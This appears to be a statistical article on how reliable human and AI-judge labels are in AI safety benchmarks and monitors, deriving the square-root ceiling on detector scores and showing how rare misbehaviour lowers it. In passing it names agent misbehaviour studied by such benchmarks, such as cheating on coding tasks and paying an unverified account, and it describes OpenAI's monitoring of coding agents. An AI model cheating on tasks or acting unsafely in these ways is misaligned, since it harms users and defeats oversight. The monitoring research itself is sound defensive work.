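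Slater and colleagues used only AI judges in their study of Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another. Three judges scored each result from 1 to 10 for one of three behaviours: complying with harmful instructions, cheating on coding tasks, or giving in to a user who pushes a bad change. The judges also scored how realistic the scenario was.

| Study | What the raters judged | Comparison | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
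|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Safe, unsafe or failed run | Two people, 216 transcripts | 97% | None given |
| Tang and colleagues | Safe, unsafe or no useful action | Two people, 158 outputs | 86% | κ = 0.78 |
| Shang and colleagues | Safety of the action | Three people per item, 84 items | 89% | α = 0.76 |
| Shang and colleagues | Type of action | Three people per item, 77 items | 78% | α = 0.73 |
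| Shang and colleagues | Recognition of risk in the agent's reasoning | Three people per item, 82 items | 64% | α = 0.51 |
| Yang and colleagues | Risk of tool calls, 0–3 | People, 128 groups of runs | 92% | None given |
| Yang and colleagues | Helpfulness, 0–3 | People, 128 groups of runs | 50% | None given |
| Li and colleagues | Source of the risk | Three people against reference labels, 50 transcripts | 85% | None given |
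| Li and colleagues | Resulting harm | Three people against reference labels, 50 transcripts | 85% | None given |
| Li and colleagues | Failure mode | Three people against reference labels, 50 transcripts | 67% | None given |
| Adeniji and colleagues | Whether the agent verified its work | Two people, 40 transcripts | 75% | κ = 0.29 |
| Slater and colleagues | Three kinds of bad behaviour, 1–10 | Three AI judges | None given | α = 0.63–0.75 |
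| Slater and colleagues | Realism of the scenario, 1–10 | Three AI judges | None given | α ≤ 0.15 |

People tend to agree more about whether an action was safe than about the thinking behind it or the best description of what went wrong. Shang and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they used the same pool of raters and the same procedure for all three questions. Their raters agreed better on six types of action than on four levels of risk recognition, so the number of possible answers does not explain the result. Similarly, annotators in the calculator audit agreed on which value the agent had carried forward in 32 of 35 cases, but agreed on whether this was a quiet replacement in only 24 of 42.

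The failure modes in *ATBench* show why descriptions are harder to agree on. In one transcript, a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, and the agent sends the money even though the account belongs to a company with a different name. The reference label is a failure to validate the tool's output, but an annotator could reasonably have chosen "unconfirmed or over-privileged action". Because the rules allow only one main failure mode, annotators can disagree even when nobody has misread the transcript.

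A specific criterion also seems to help. Chen and colleagues don't report kappa, but their results allow an estimate. Their AI evaluator rated about a third of the three sampled agents' benchmark runs as safe. If the audited transcripts had a similar mix, chance agreement would be about 0.56 and kappa about 0.94. However, the raters applied criteria that someone else had written, so their agreement shows that the criteria are clear but doesn't show whether they are right.

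Comparisons between studies are much weaker than comparisons within one. Li and colleagues call their figures inter-annotator agreement, but they compare each annotator with the final audited labels, not with another annotator. One annotator matched the audited failure mode on 35 of the 50 transcripts and another on 30, so the two could have agreed with each other on as few as 15 transcripts or as many as 45. The agreement expected by chance also differs between studies, which the raw percentages don't take into account. Yang and colleagues report 92–99.5% agreement when annotators checked whether sets of related tasks met the design rules. I leave those checks out of the table because they concern the tasks, not the agents' behaviour.

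One of these checks was whether the authorised and unauthorised versions really differ, and the sets passed it 98% of the time. At that pass rate, two annotators would agree on about 96% of sets by chance, and the observed agreement was 96.4%.

Slater and colleagues call the AI judges' agreement on behaviours moderate. They attribute the very low alpha for realism to scores that mostly fell in a narrow band, which is plausible because reliability falls when the items differ little. Even so, one judge's realism score is a poor guide to which of two scenarios is more realistic. An average over many runs and all three judges could still detect a large difference between two sets of scenarios.

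## Calculating the highest score a detector can reach

The highest correlation a detector can reach with the labels is $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the labels' reliability. This follows from the definitions of reliability and correlation. Many researchers instead treat the agreement between two people as the limit. When reliability is 0.64, they would set the limit at 0.64, but a good detector can score as high as 0.80.

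### Why the limit is a square root

Let $f$ be a detector's score for a transcript and $L$ the label from a rater drawn at random from the pool. The label is the consensus score plus an error, $L = T + E$, so

$$\mathrm{cov}(f, L) = \mathrm{cov}(f, T) + \mathrm{cov}(f, E)$$

The last term is zero. The detector's score depends only on the transcript, and on any given transcript the errors of randomly drawn raters average zero. They therefore also average zero across all the transcripts that get a particular score, which leaves

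$$\mathrm{cov}(f, L) = \mathrm{cov}(f, T)$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The labels have a larger standard deviation than the consensus scores, because they contain error as well, and the ratio of the two is $\sigma_T / \sigma_L = \sqrt{R}$. So

$$\mathrm{corr}(f, L) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(f, T)}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_L} = \mathrm{corr}(f, T) \times \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_L} = \mathrm{corr}(f, T) \times \sqrt{R}$$

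No correlation can exceed 1, so the detector's correlation with the labels is at most $\sqrt{R}$. If the reliability $R$ is 0.64, a detector that correlates at 0.70 with the consensus score will correlate at 0.56 with single labels.

The proof doesn't require errors to be equally large on every transcript. This matters for yes/no labels, whose errors vary most on transcripts where raters disagree.

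The same formula gives the agreement between two people. Put the consensus score itself in place of $f$, and its correlation with one rater's label is $\sqrt{R}$. A second rater's label therefore correlates at $\sqrt{R}$ with the consensus score, and putting that label in place of $f$ gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(L_1, L_2) = \sqrt{R} \times \sqrt{R} = R$$

Two raters agree with each other less than a perfect detector agrees with either of them, because both raters' labels contain error. The gap is widest at a reliability of 0.25, where two raters correlate at 0.25 and a perfect detector correlates with one rater at 0.50. It almost disappears as reliability approaches 1.

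Many benchmarks report kappa instead of a correlation, and the limit applies to kappa too. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of transcripts that the detector and the rater call unsafe, and let $c$ be the covariance between their verdicts. Some rearranging gives

$$\kappa = \frac{c}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\right]} \qquad \phi = \frac{c}{\sqrt{p(1-q) \times q(1-p)}}$$

Kappa divides by the ordinary average of two numbers, and phi divides by their geometric mean. The ordinary average is never smaller than the geometric mean, so kappa can't exceed phi when agreement is positive. Kappa and phi are equal when the detector and the rater flag the same share of transcripts. In the table of 81 transcripts from the calculator experiment, the detector credited verification more often than the reviewer did, which is why kappa (0.29) was lower than phi (0.33). *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation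 Metrics* (2024) gives the same inequality for any number of categories. For ordered scales, Uto shows that kappa with squared weights is roughly the correlation multiplied by a factor of at most 1, which shrinks when the two sets of scores have different averages or spreads.

A builder can now use an agreement study to calculate the highest score a detector can reach. Tang and colleagues' kappa of 0.78 for labels on phone agents gives a limit of 0.88. In the calculator experiment, two annotators judged verification on a random sample of 40 transcripts and had a kappa of 0.29, which gives a limit of 0.54. The interval for their kappa ran from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the limit could be as high as 0.84 or close to zero.

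### The dispute over human agreement

Many researchers in language processing have long believed that detectors can't score higher than human agreement. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six papers that assert this, including one in which Resnik and Lin wrote that human agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". None of the six cited a source. Boguslav and Cohen looked for one and hired a professional search service to look too, but neither search found any.

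The searches found counterexamples in six papers, where 20 systems scored higher than the level of agreement between human annotators. The tasks included picking out terms in clinical notes, finding heart attacks in medical records and detecting lies in recordings of trials. The median human agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

Some of these cases are weaker than they look, because they mostly compare an F1 score with a measure of human agreement. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are positive) and recall (the share of positive items that the system flags). It is equivalent to kappa when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when people mark phrases in a long text, but otherwise it can be much higher. For the same reason, F1 scores and raw agreement rates are not comparable with $\sqrt{R}$. In the earlier benchmark with consensus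 scores of 0.9 and 0.1, a perfect detector matches 90% of single labels, but its correlation with them is only 0.80.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using the same measure for the annotators' agreement with each other and the model's agreement with them. They simulated two annotators labelling items, each represented by a number, $x$, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Each annotator called an item positive with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, so labels for items near zero were close to a coin toss. They trained a simple model on 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator, and tested it on 100 that both had labelled. Over 100 repetitions, kappa averaged 0.16 between the two annotators and 0.35 between the model and the annotators.

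The model's agreement with the annotators was more than twice their agreement with each other, but it stayed below the limit of $\sqrt{0.16} = 0.40$. The two annotators followed the same formula, so the result also applies to one person labelling everything twice.

Part of the remaining gap arises because the model answered only yes or no. It treated an item with $x = 0.1$ and one with $x = 3$ alike, even though their consensus scores are 0.52 and 0.95. A graded score can reflect that difference. Using the annotators' formula instead of the simulated labels gives a reliability of 0.17, a limit of 0.42 for a graded score and a maximum of 0.35 for a yes/no answer. The model had therefore already done as well as any yes/no detector could.

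A yes/no detector reaches $\sqrt{R}$ only if the consensus score takes just two values, as in the example with 0.9 and 0.1. If consensus scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, $\sqrt{R}$ is 0.58 and the best yes/no detector gets 0.50. This shortfall depends on how the consensus scores are spread, so it can't be calculated from reliability alone.

Richie and colleagues then complicated the simulation by giving the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, varying how consistent their answers were, withholding from the model a second variable that the annotators used, and adding randomness to the model's output. The model's average F1 score was higher than the annotators' in 46 of the 54 combinations of these conditions. In all eight exceptions the model lacked information that the annotators had, and in seven of them its output was also random.

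The model's lead widened when the two annotators had different thresholds, because it learned a threshold between theirs that was closer to each one than they were to each other. The model also led in the case the researchers consider realistic, where the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the model lacked a little information.

Uto ran a similar test with graded scores, adding increasing noise to simulated essay marks from 0 to 10. The estimated limit stayed within about 0.01 of what a perfect scorer achieved. At the highest noise level, weighted kappa was 0.80 between the perfect scorer and the averaged marks, and 0.48 between two raters.

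The old belief has some basis, since low human agreement predicts low scores. The rank correlation between human agreement and system performance was 0.81 across Boguslav and Cohen's 20 systems. This is expected if the limit is $\sqrt{R}$, which falls when $R$ falls. Older models were also so far from perfect that they usually scored below human agreement, and it was easy to mistake that pattern for a law.

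The mistake can make a team abandon a useful benchmark. Richie and colleagues describe how Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, partly because models had matched the level of agreement between human raters on older tests such as WordSim-353. But WordSim's target for each pair is the average of 13 people's ratings, which is much more reliable than one person's rating.

### Averaging several raters

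Averaging $k$ independent labels leaves the consensus score unchanged and divides the error variance by $k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

$$R_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)/k} = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

Psychometricians call this the Spearman–Brown formula, after two researchers who published it separately in 1910. The limit for a detector scored against the average is $\sqrt{R_k}$.

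| Reliability of one label | Limit, 1 rater | Limit, mean of 3 | Limit, mean of 5 | Limit, mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first few extra raters help most, especially where agreement is low. How many are worth paying for also depends on what causes the disagreement.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim by repeating its rating exercise twice, each time collecting 13 new ratings for each of the 353 word pairs. Between the two repetitions, reliability was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for averages of 13. The corresponding figures in the original data were 0.59 and 0.95. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula predicted well how reliability rose as more ratings were averaged. The limit for models on WordSim was thus about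 0.97, far above the agreement between individual raters.

Wong and Paritosh complain that researchers often average their labels but report only the reliability of a single label. They recommend reporting both the single-label reliability, which describes the labelling process, and the reliability of the averaged labels, which describes the data people use.

The formula assumes that every item has the same number of ratings, which was not true in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026). A single rating of how safe a place looks in an image had a reliability of only 0.138 in that study. The limit rises from 0.37 for one rating to 0.78 for ten and 0.87 for twenty. The study reports a limit of 0.74, which matches the mean of 7.4 ratings per image. But half the images had five ratings or fewer, and the limit for those is at most 0.67.

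*SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning and the brain, deals with the same problem by repeatedly drawing eight ratings for each item, since its items had between 8 and 20. In three sets of judgements, single ratings had reliabilities of 0.400, 0.271 and 0.245, which gives limits of 0.92, 0.87 and 0.85 for averages of eight.

A builder with many raters can also split them in half. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) randomly divided 25 people into groups of 12 and 13, averaged each group's ratings of every image and correlated the two sets of averages. It then used the Spearman–Brown formula with $k = 2$ to estimate the reliability of the full group's averages, and took the square root. It repeated this for 20 random splits, since any one split could give a high correlation by chance.

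None of this applies directly to majority votes, which are more common than averages in safety benchmarks. A vote counts 2–1 the same as 3–0. If a transcript has a consensus score of $T$, three raters will return a majority for "unsafe" with probability

$$T^2(3 - 2T)$$

When $T$ is 0.9, this is 0.97, so the vote removes most of the error. In a benchmark split evenly between consensus scores of 0.9 and 0.1, a detector can reach 0.94 against the majority of three and 0.92 against their average. If the consensus scores are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the average has the higher limit, at 0.33 compared with 0.30 for the majority. Voting helps when most raters agree about each transcript, but it discards useful information when they are nearly split.

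Wong and Paritosh know of no formula that gives the reliability of a majority vote from the reliability of one label, so they measure it instead. Two separate groups of $k$ raters label the same transcripts, each group takes a majority vote, and the agreement between the two votes serves as $R$. For a majority of five, this requires ten raters per transcript, but only on a sample of the transcripts. A benchmark builder can also simulate the second group by resampling the existing labels, though this bootstrap tends to need about 20 labels per item. It worked with WordSim's 13 labels per item, giving a reliability of 0.953, compared with 0.950 from the formula for averages.

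### What a single rater would score

A team that wants a detector to replace one of its reviewers has less use for the score of a perfect detector. It needs to know how well a typical reviewer would do on the same benchmark. A reviewer correlates at $\sqrt{R}$ with the consensus score, so the expected correlation with the average of $k$ other raters is

$$\sqrt{R} \times \sqrt{R_k} = \sqrt{R\,R_k}$$

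Uto calls this the human-like ceiling, although a detector can exceed it. The reviewer must not be one of the $k$ raters, because the average would then include the reviewer's errors and the correlation would be too high.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) has unusually good data for comparing these figures, because about 80 trained raters scored the same 140 English speeches, most by second-language speakers. For fluency, one rater's score had a reliability of 0.371 and the average of all the raters had 0.979. The highest possible correlation with that average is therefore 0.99, and a typical single rater should reach 0.60. When Uehara compared individual raters with the consensus, their average correlation was 0.62, close to the prediction. Two raters correlated with each other at only 0.39.

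Uehara's automatic scorer reached 0.82 on the 130 learners' speeches with usable audio. That is better than 81% of the raters but well short of 0.99. The "single-human ceiling" in the paper's title is the average rater's 0.62. More than half the raters exceeded that average, because some weak raters pulled it below the median of 0.73. The best rater reached 0.88. A team choosing between the scorer and one trained person has good reason to consider the scorer, though the scorer also has plenty of room for improvement.

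Uto found the same order in two collections of marked essays, each with two raters per essay.

| Labels | Two raters with each other | One rater with the average | Limit | Best automatic scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of speech, about 80 raters (Uehara) | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Student essays, mean of eight prompts (Uto) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Essays by English learners, mean of six traits (Uto) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

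The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Uehara's figures are mostly rank correlations and Uto's are weighted kappas. The results for the two best essay scorers aren't strictly comparable with Uto's limits either, because their developers used slightly different labels or split the data differently. The averages also hide differences between prompts. On the student essays, the best scorer beat human agreement on five prompts, tied on one and fell short on two. No scorer reached the limit on any prompt or trait.

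A similar formula applies to a detector that gives different scores when a team runs or trains it again. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, the researchers trained ten versions of each model and used the average correlation between versions as the model's own reliability, $R_f$. The highest correlation to expect between one version and the human average is then about

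$$\sqrt{R_f\,R_k}$$

Variation in an AI judge's verdicts between runs lowers its score in the same way. This part of the shortfall comes from the detector, so averaging several runs would reduce it without new human labels.

### Misread limits in recent papers

*MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic audit of medical research "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and code for AI agents. Two experts gave each of 75 skills a quality score out of 100. The intraclass correlation between the experts was 0.300, which the paper calls a "realistic reference ceiling". The audit's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.449 with the average of the two experts' scores.

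The first figure compares one expert with another, and the second compares the audit with an average of two experts, which contains less error. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that average has a reliability of 0.46, so the highest score a detector can reach against it is 0.68. A typical single expert should score about 0.37 against the same average. The audit's 0.449 is higher, but its 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.61, so it may be no better than an expert. On whether to release a skill, the decision that matters most in practice, the audit agreed slightly less with the experts' joint decision (weighted kappa 0.215) than the experts agreed with each other (0.270).

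The limit of 0.68 is only a rough estimate. The interval for the experts' agreement runs from 0.08 to 0.49, so the limit could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.81. A builder should carry the interval through the formula in this way, because a single figure can look far more certain than it is.

*SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), a system for recommending skills to agents, also treats the kappa between two annotators as a "human ceiling". Using kappa instead of its square root makes little difference there, since the kappas were 0.965 and 0.927 and their square roots are 0.98 and 0.96.

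Agreement between people is still a sensible benchmark for deciding whether a detector can replace one of them. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, two AI judges agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. For the label "unsafe", the kappa between judges and annotators was 0.71 on the models' reasoning and 0.74 on their final responses. These results support using the judges in place of a person, but they don't show that the judges are as good as the labels allow. If the kappa between annotators on reasoning was also about 0.71, the highest kappa a judge could have reached was 0.84.

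A detector's agreement with one particular rater can exceed $\sqrt{R}$ even when nothing is wrong. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which tests how instructions to pursue profit affect language models, two annotators coded 100 observations and had a kappa of 0.557 with each other, so the limit is $\sqrt{0.557} \approx 0.75$. A panel of AI judges had a kappa of 0.550 with the first annotator and 0.822 with the second.

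The limit applies to a rater drawn at random, and the second annotator may simply make fewer errors than the first. For two named raters there is a better check. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be their correlations with the consensus score. If their errors are unrelated, they correlate with each other at $\rho_1\rho_2$, and a detector can reach at most $\rho_1$ with the first and $\rho_2$ with the second. So

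$$\mathrm{corr}(f, L_1) \times \mathrm{corr}(f, L_2) \le \mathrm{corr}(L_1, L_2)$$

If we treat the kappas as approximate correlations, the left side is 0.550 × 0.822, or 0.45, which is below 0.557. The panel also passes on the study's main question, whether a response was permissive. Its kappas on that question were 0.705 and 0.805, and their product, 0.57, is below the 0.677 between the annotators. A product above the annotators' kappa would suggest a chance result or a detector whose errors resemble the annotators' errors.

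Another possible mistake is leaving out the square root. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) compared language models with averaged human ratings of 316 physical attributes. In the appendix, they call the intraclass correlation of the averaged ratings a "natural upper bound" on a model's correlation. The formula just below that sentence and the figure in the main text both use the square root of the intraclass correlation, so only the wording is wrong. But anyone who followed that wording when building a new benchmark would set the limit too low.

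Wan, Lin and Kreiss also point out that a model's measured correlation can exceed even the correct limit by chance, because the test set is finite. So one result slightly above $\sqrt{R}$ does not prove that the reliability estimate is wrong.

### Labels with more than two categories

An ordinary correlation makes no sense for categories without an order, such as the failure modes in *ATBench*. For these the builder can calculate the highest possible accuracy instead. Suppose 60% of the pool would put a transcript in category A, 30% in B and 10% in C. The best any detector can do is answer A, which will disagree with a randomly drawn rater 40% of the time. In general, if $p(y)$ is the share of the pool that would choose category $y$, the lowest possible error rate on that transcript is

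$$e^* = 1 - \max_y p(y)$$

Averaging $e^*$ over all transcripts gives the lowest error rate for the whole benchmark. This quantity is the Bayes error.

Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, gives a looser limit. It starts from the entropy $H$ of the raters' choices, a measure in bits of how divided they are. With $K$ categories, a detector's error rate $e$ must satisfy

$$H \le h(e) + e\log_2(K-1)$$

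where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability $e$. In the example, $H$ is 1.30 bits and the inequality requires an error rate of at least 36%. The true minimum is 40%, so Fano's limit makes the task look slightly easier than it is. With only two categories the two methods give the same answer for each transcript. Fano's version is mainly useful to someone who can estimate the entropy but not the individual shares.

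Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applies both to GoEmotions, a collection of comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Inoshita uses the Bayes error as the main limit and insists that it match how the benchmark scores a model. A limit for agreement with a random annotator doesn't apply to a benchmark that scores against the majority vote.

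GoEmotions has only about 3.4 annotators per comment, and so few labels make people seem to agree more than they do. For a yes/no label with a consensus score of 0.8, the lowest possible error rate is 20%. But three raters will all agree 52% of the time, and a builder who took their labels at face value would conclude that a perfect detector never errs on those items. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the builder's estimate of the lowest possible error rate would be 16%.

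Different statistical corrections give different results. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, Inoshita's estimates of the lowest possible error rate ranged from 26% to 39%. Depending on the estimate, between 38% and 103% of one classifier's errors were unavoidable for any model. The 103% figure is impossible, because it would mean the classifier had beaten the limit. After also allowing for careless labelling, the only claim consistent with every estimate was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

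## How rare misbehaviour lowers the limit

The misbehaviour that oversight teams look for is usually rare. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that by March 2026 OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had reviewed tens of millions of runs. It had raised no alerts of the highest severity and about 1,000 of moderate severity, many of which came from deliberate red-teaming. When so few transcripts are unsafe, even careful raters produce labels with low reliability, and a flawless detector scores poorly against those labels.

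### A model of yes/no labels

Suppose every transcript is in fact either unsafe or safe, and let the base rate, $\pi$, be the share that are unsafe. A rater labels an unsafe transcript "unsafe" with probability $s$ (sensitivity) and a safe one "safe" with probability $c$ (specificity). All raters have the same $s$ and $c$, and their errors are independent given the transcript's true status. Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, used this model to define kappa for a population instead of a single table of counts.

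The share of transcripts that a rater labels unsafe is

$$P = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)$$

Two raters both choose "unsafe" with probability $\pi s^2 + (1-\pi)(1-c)^2$. Subtracting $P^2$ gives the covariance between their labels, which simplifies to $\pi(1-\pi)(s+c-1)^2$. Because the two raters use "unsafe" equally often, kappa equals phi, and both are this covariance divided by the variance of a label:

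$$\kappa = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(s+c-1)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

The covariance between the truth and one rater's label is $\pi s - \pi P$, or $\pi(1-\pi)(s+c-1)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$\phi(\text{truth}, \text{label}) = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(s+c-1)}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)\,P(1-P)}}$$

The square of this equals $\kappa$. A flawless detector's verdicts always match the truth, so its phi with the labels is $\sqrt{\kappa}$, the same as the general limit $\sqrt{R}$. A yes/no detector can reach that limit here because the consensus score takes only two values, $s$ and $1-c$.

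Suppose raters catch 80% of unsafe transcripts and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, so $s = 0.80$ and $c = 0.95$. The last three columns show the highest phi any detector can reach, and the recall (measured sensitivity) and AUROC of a perfect detector.

| Base rate | Raw agreement, two raters | Kappa, two raters | Limit on phi | Flawless detector's recall | Flawless detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
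| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The raters are equally good in every row, but the share of "unsafe" labels that are mistakes grows as unsafe transcripts become rarer. At a base rate of 1%, a set of 1,000 transcripts has 10 unsafe ones, and a rater flags 8 of them. The rater also flags 5% of the 990 safe transcripts, or about 50. So roughly 58 transcripts are labelled "unsafe", and about six in seven of those labels are wrong. The flawless detector flags only the 10 unsafe transcripts, so the benchmark counts the 50 mislabelled safe ones as misses.

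The flawless detector's measured precision is 80% at every base rate, because raters confirm 8 of every 10 transcripts it flags. A builder who sees 80% precision and 14% recall could easily conclude that the detector is too cautious and lower its threshold, which would make it worse.

Differences between detectors shrink too. If its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.555 at the 1% base rate, while the flawless detector scores 0.569. Telling them apart would require a very large benchmark.

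When the behaviour is rare, a builder can raise the limit mainly by reducing the raters' false positives. At the 1% base rate, raising sensitivity from 0.80 to 1.00 only moves kappa from 0.10 to 0.16. Raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 instead moves kappa to 0.35, and a specificity of 0.999 would bring it to 0.71.

### The dispute over kappa

Statisticians and clinicians have argued about this behaviour for decades. In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti called it a paradox that two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners looked at 60 eyes and judged whether the animal should be used for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were "yes" and one was "no". When the researchers changed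 the split to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

Critics of kappa say that a measure of rater quality shouldn't change this much when only the mix of cases has changed. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, describe a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. At a base rate of 1%, its kappa is 0.14, which counts as poor under common guidelines, though a clinic might still find the test useful. Near that base rate, kappa rises by about 0.12 for each extra percentage point of base rate but by only 0.003 for each extra point of sensitivity, so it is almost useless for finding out whether raters catch the real cases.

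Kappa is also very unstable when misbehaviour is rare. Erdmann and colleagues cite an example with 100 subjects and two raters, in which changing one label lowers kappa from 1.0 to 0.66. That happens when both raters flag the same two subjects and one rater then withdraws one flag.

In 1993, Byrt and colleagues proposed one alternative to kappa, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). With two categories it equals $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is raw agreement, so the base rate affects it only through $p_o$. Another alternative, Gwet's AC1, assumes that raters guess at random on some items and are certain about the rest, and estimates chance agreement as $2P(1-P)$. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 because it stays close to the observed agreement when one category dominates. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports both measures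 alongside kappa, citing kappa's sensitivity to prevalence.

The defenders reply that a low kappa is accurate information about the labels. In the breeding example, at least one examiner said "no" to eight eyes, and both said it to only one of them, so nobody should rely on either examiner's "no". In Kraemer's model, kappa equals the chance that a second rater flags a transcript the first rater labelled unsafe, minus the chance that the second rater flags one the first labelled safe. In the 1% row of the table, those chances are 15% and 5%, so kappa is 0.10, a difference too small for the label to separate many cases.

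Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, add that AC1, kappa's main rival, has a worse problem. AC1 subtracts the rate at which independent raters would *disagree*, rather than agree, and this rate shrinks as one category becomes more dominant. AC1 can therefore be close to 1 for raters whose answers are unrelated. Two people who each flag a random 2% of transcripts would have an AC1 of 0.96 and a kappa of zero. In an example from the paper, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items and disagree as often as those rates allow, and AC1 is still 0.76.

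Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. At a low base rate, kappa is a bad guide to how skilled the raters are. $s$ and $c$ are better guides, and Erdmann and colleagues recommend using them when the truth is available. But kappa is the right number for calculating the limit on a detector's score, because that limit falls as the base rate falls. Neither PABAK nor AC1 can replace it in the formula. Between the first and last rows of the table, PABAK rises from 0.59 to 0.81 and AC1 from 0.59 to 0.89. Taking the square root of 0.81 would give a limit of 0.90 for a flawless detector, when it can only reach 0.32.

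In *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988), Thompson and Walter linked kappa to how much misclassification weakens an observed association, and the limit uses kappa in the same way. They also warned that measurement quality may vary and that two raters' errors may not be independent.

Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement on positives and agreement on negatives as two separate figures. This is the least controversial remedy, and it needs no extra data. For the raters in the 1% row, agreement is 15% on positives and 95% on negatives, so the problem is clearly with the positives.

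### Enriching the test set

Since the limit is so much higher at a base rate of 50%, a builder may want to add unsafe transcripts until they make up half the benchmark. Adding them also makes the estimate of a detector's sensitivity more precise. A random draw of 1,000 transcripts at the 1% base rate contains about 10 unsafe ones, and if a detector catches 9 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to over 99%. With 500 unsafe transcripts and 450 caught, the interval runs from about 87% to 93%.

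The results then describe the enriched set, and the builder has to reweight them to describe ordinary traffic. If a detector has a true sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, 95% of its flags are correct in a balanced set, but only 15% are correct at a base rate of 1%. Reweighting gives the second figure by weighting each transcript by the number of ordinary transcripts it represents. But if the builder reweights the human labels in the same way, the old limit returns, because 1% of the weighted set is unsafe and the raters' false positives again outnumber the real cases. Enrichment gives more precise estimates of how a detector handles each kind of transcript, but it doesn't make an individual label more trustworthy in ordinary traffic.

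Balancing the set also shifts label error into the measured false-positive rate. In a set of 500 unsafe and 500 safe transcripts, raters who miss 20% of the unsafe ones will label 100 of them safe. A flawless detector would flag all 100, and the benchmark would count them as false alarms. The detector's measured false-positive rate would be 17%, compared with 0.2% in a random draw at the 1% base rate.

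Methodologists disagree about whether to measure agreement on a balanced sample. Erdmann and colleagues list several papers that recommend it, including those by Feinstein, Cicchetti and Byrt, and argue that this advice is wrong. A kappa of 0.50 from a sample with a base rate of 10% can correspond to only 0.10 in a population with a base rate of 1%. They insist on a random sample from the population the result is supposed to describe. For calculating a limit, the agreement sample and the benchmark should at least have the same mix of cases.

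All of these conversions assume that $s$ and $c$ stay fixed when the mix changes, but they may not. Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern (1996), in *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement*, compared diagnoses of drug dependence under two editions of the American psychiatric manual in 370 substance users, then in narrower groups with higher base rates. About 16% of the full sample had an opiate diagnosis under the newer edition. Judged against that edition, the older one's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.97. Among people with at least one symptom of dependence, the base rate was 66%. Sensitivity was still 0.97, but specificity dropped to 0.73 and kappa fell from 0.90 to 0.73.

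The narrower group left out people who barely used opiates, who are easy to classify as not dependent. Similarly, if the builder of an oversight benchmark throws out obviously safe runs and keeps the near misses, raters will have a higher false positive rate on what remains. Unsafe transcripts added to the benchmark may also differ from those seen in deployment, since red-teaming runs are often more blatant than what a deployed agent does unprompted. The safest design divides runs into groups, such as those that a quick screen marked suspicious and those that it didn't, then samples at random within each group and estimates $s$ and $c$ separately for each.

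### Checking only some of the transcripts

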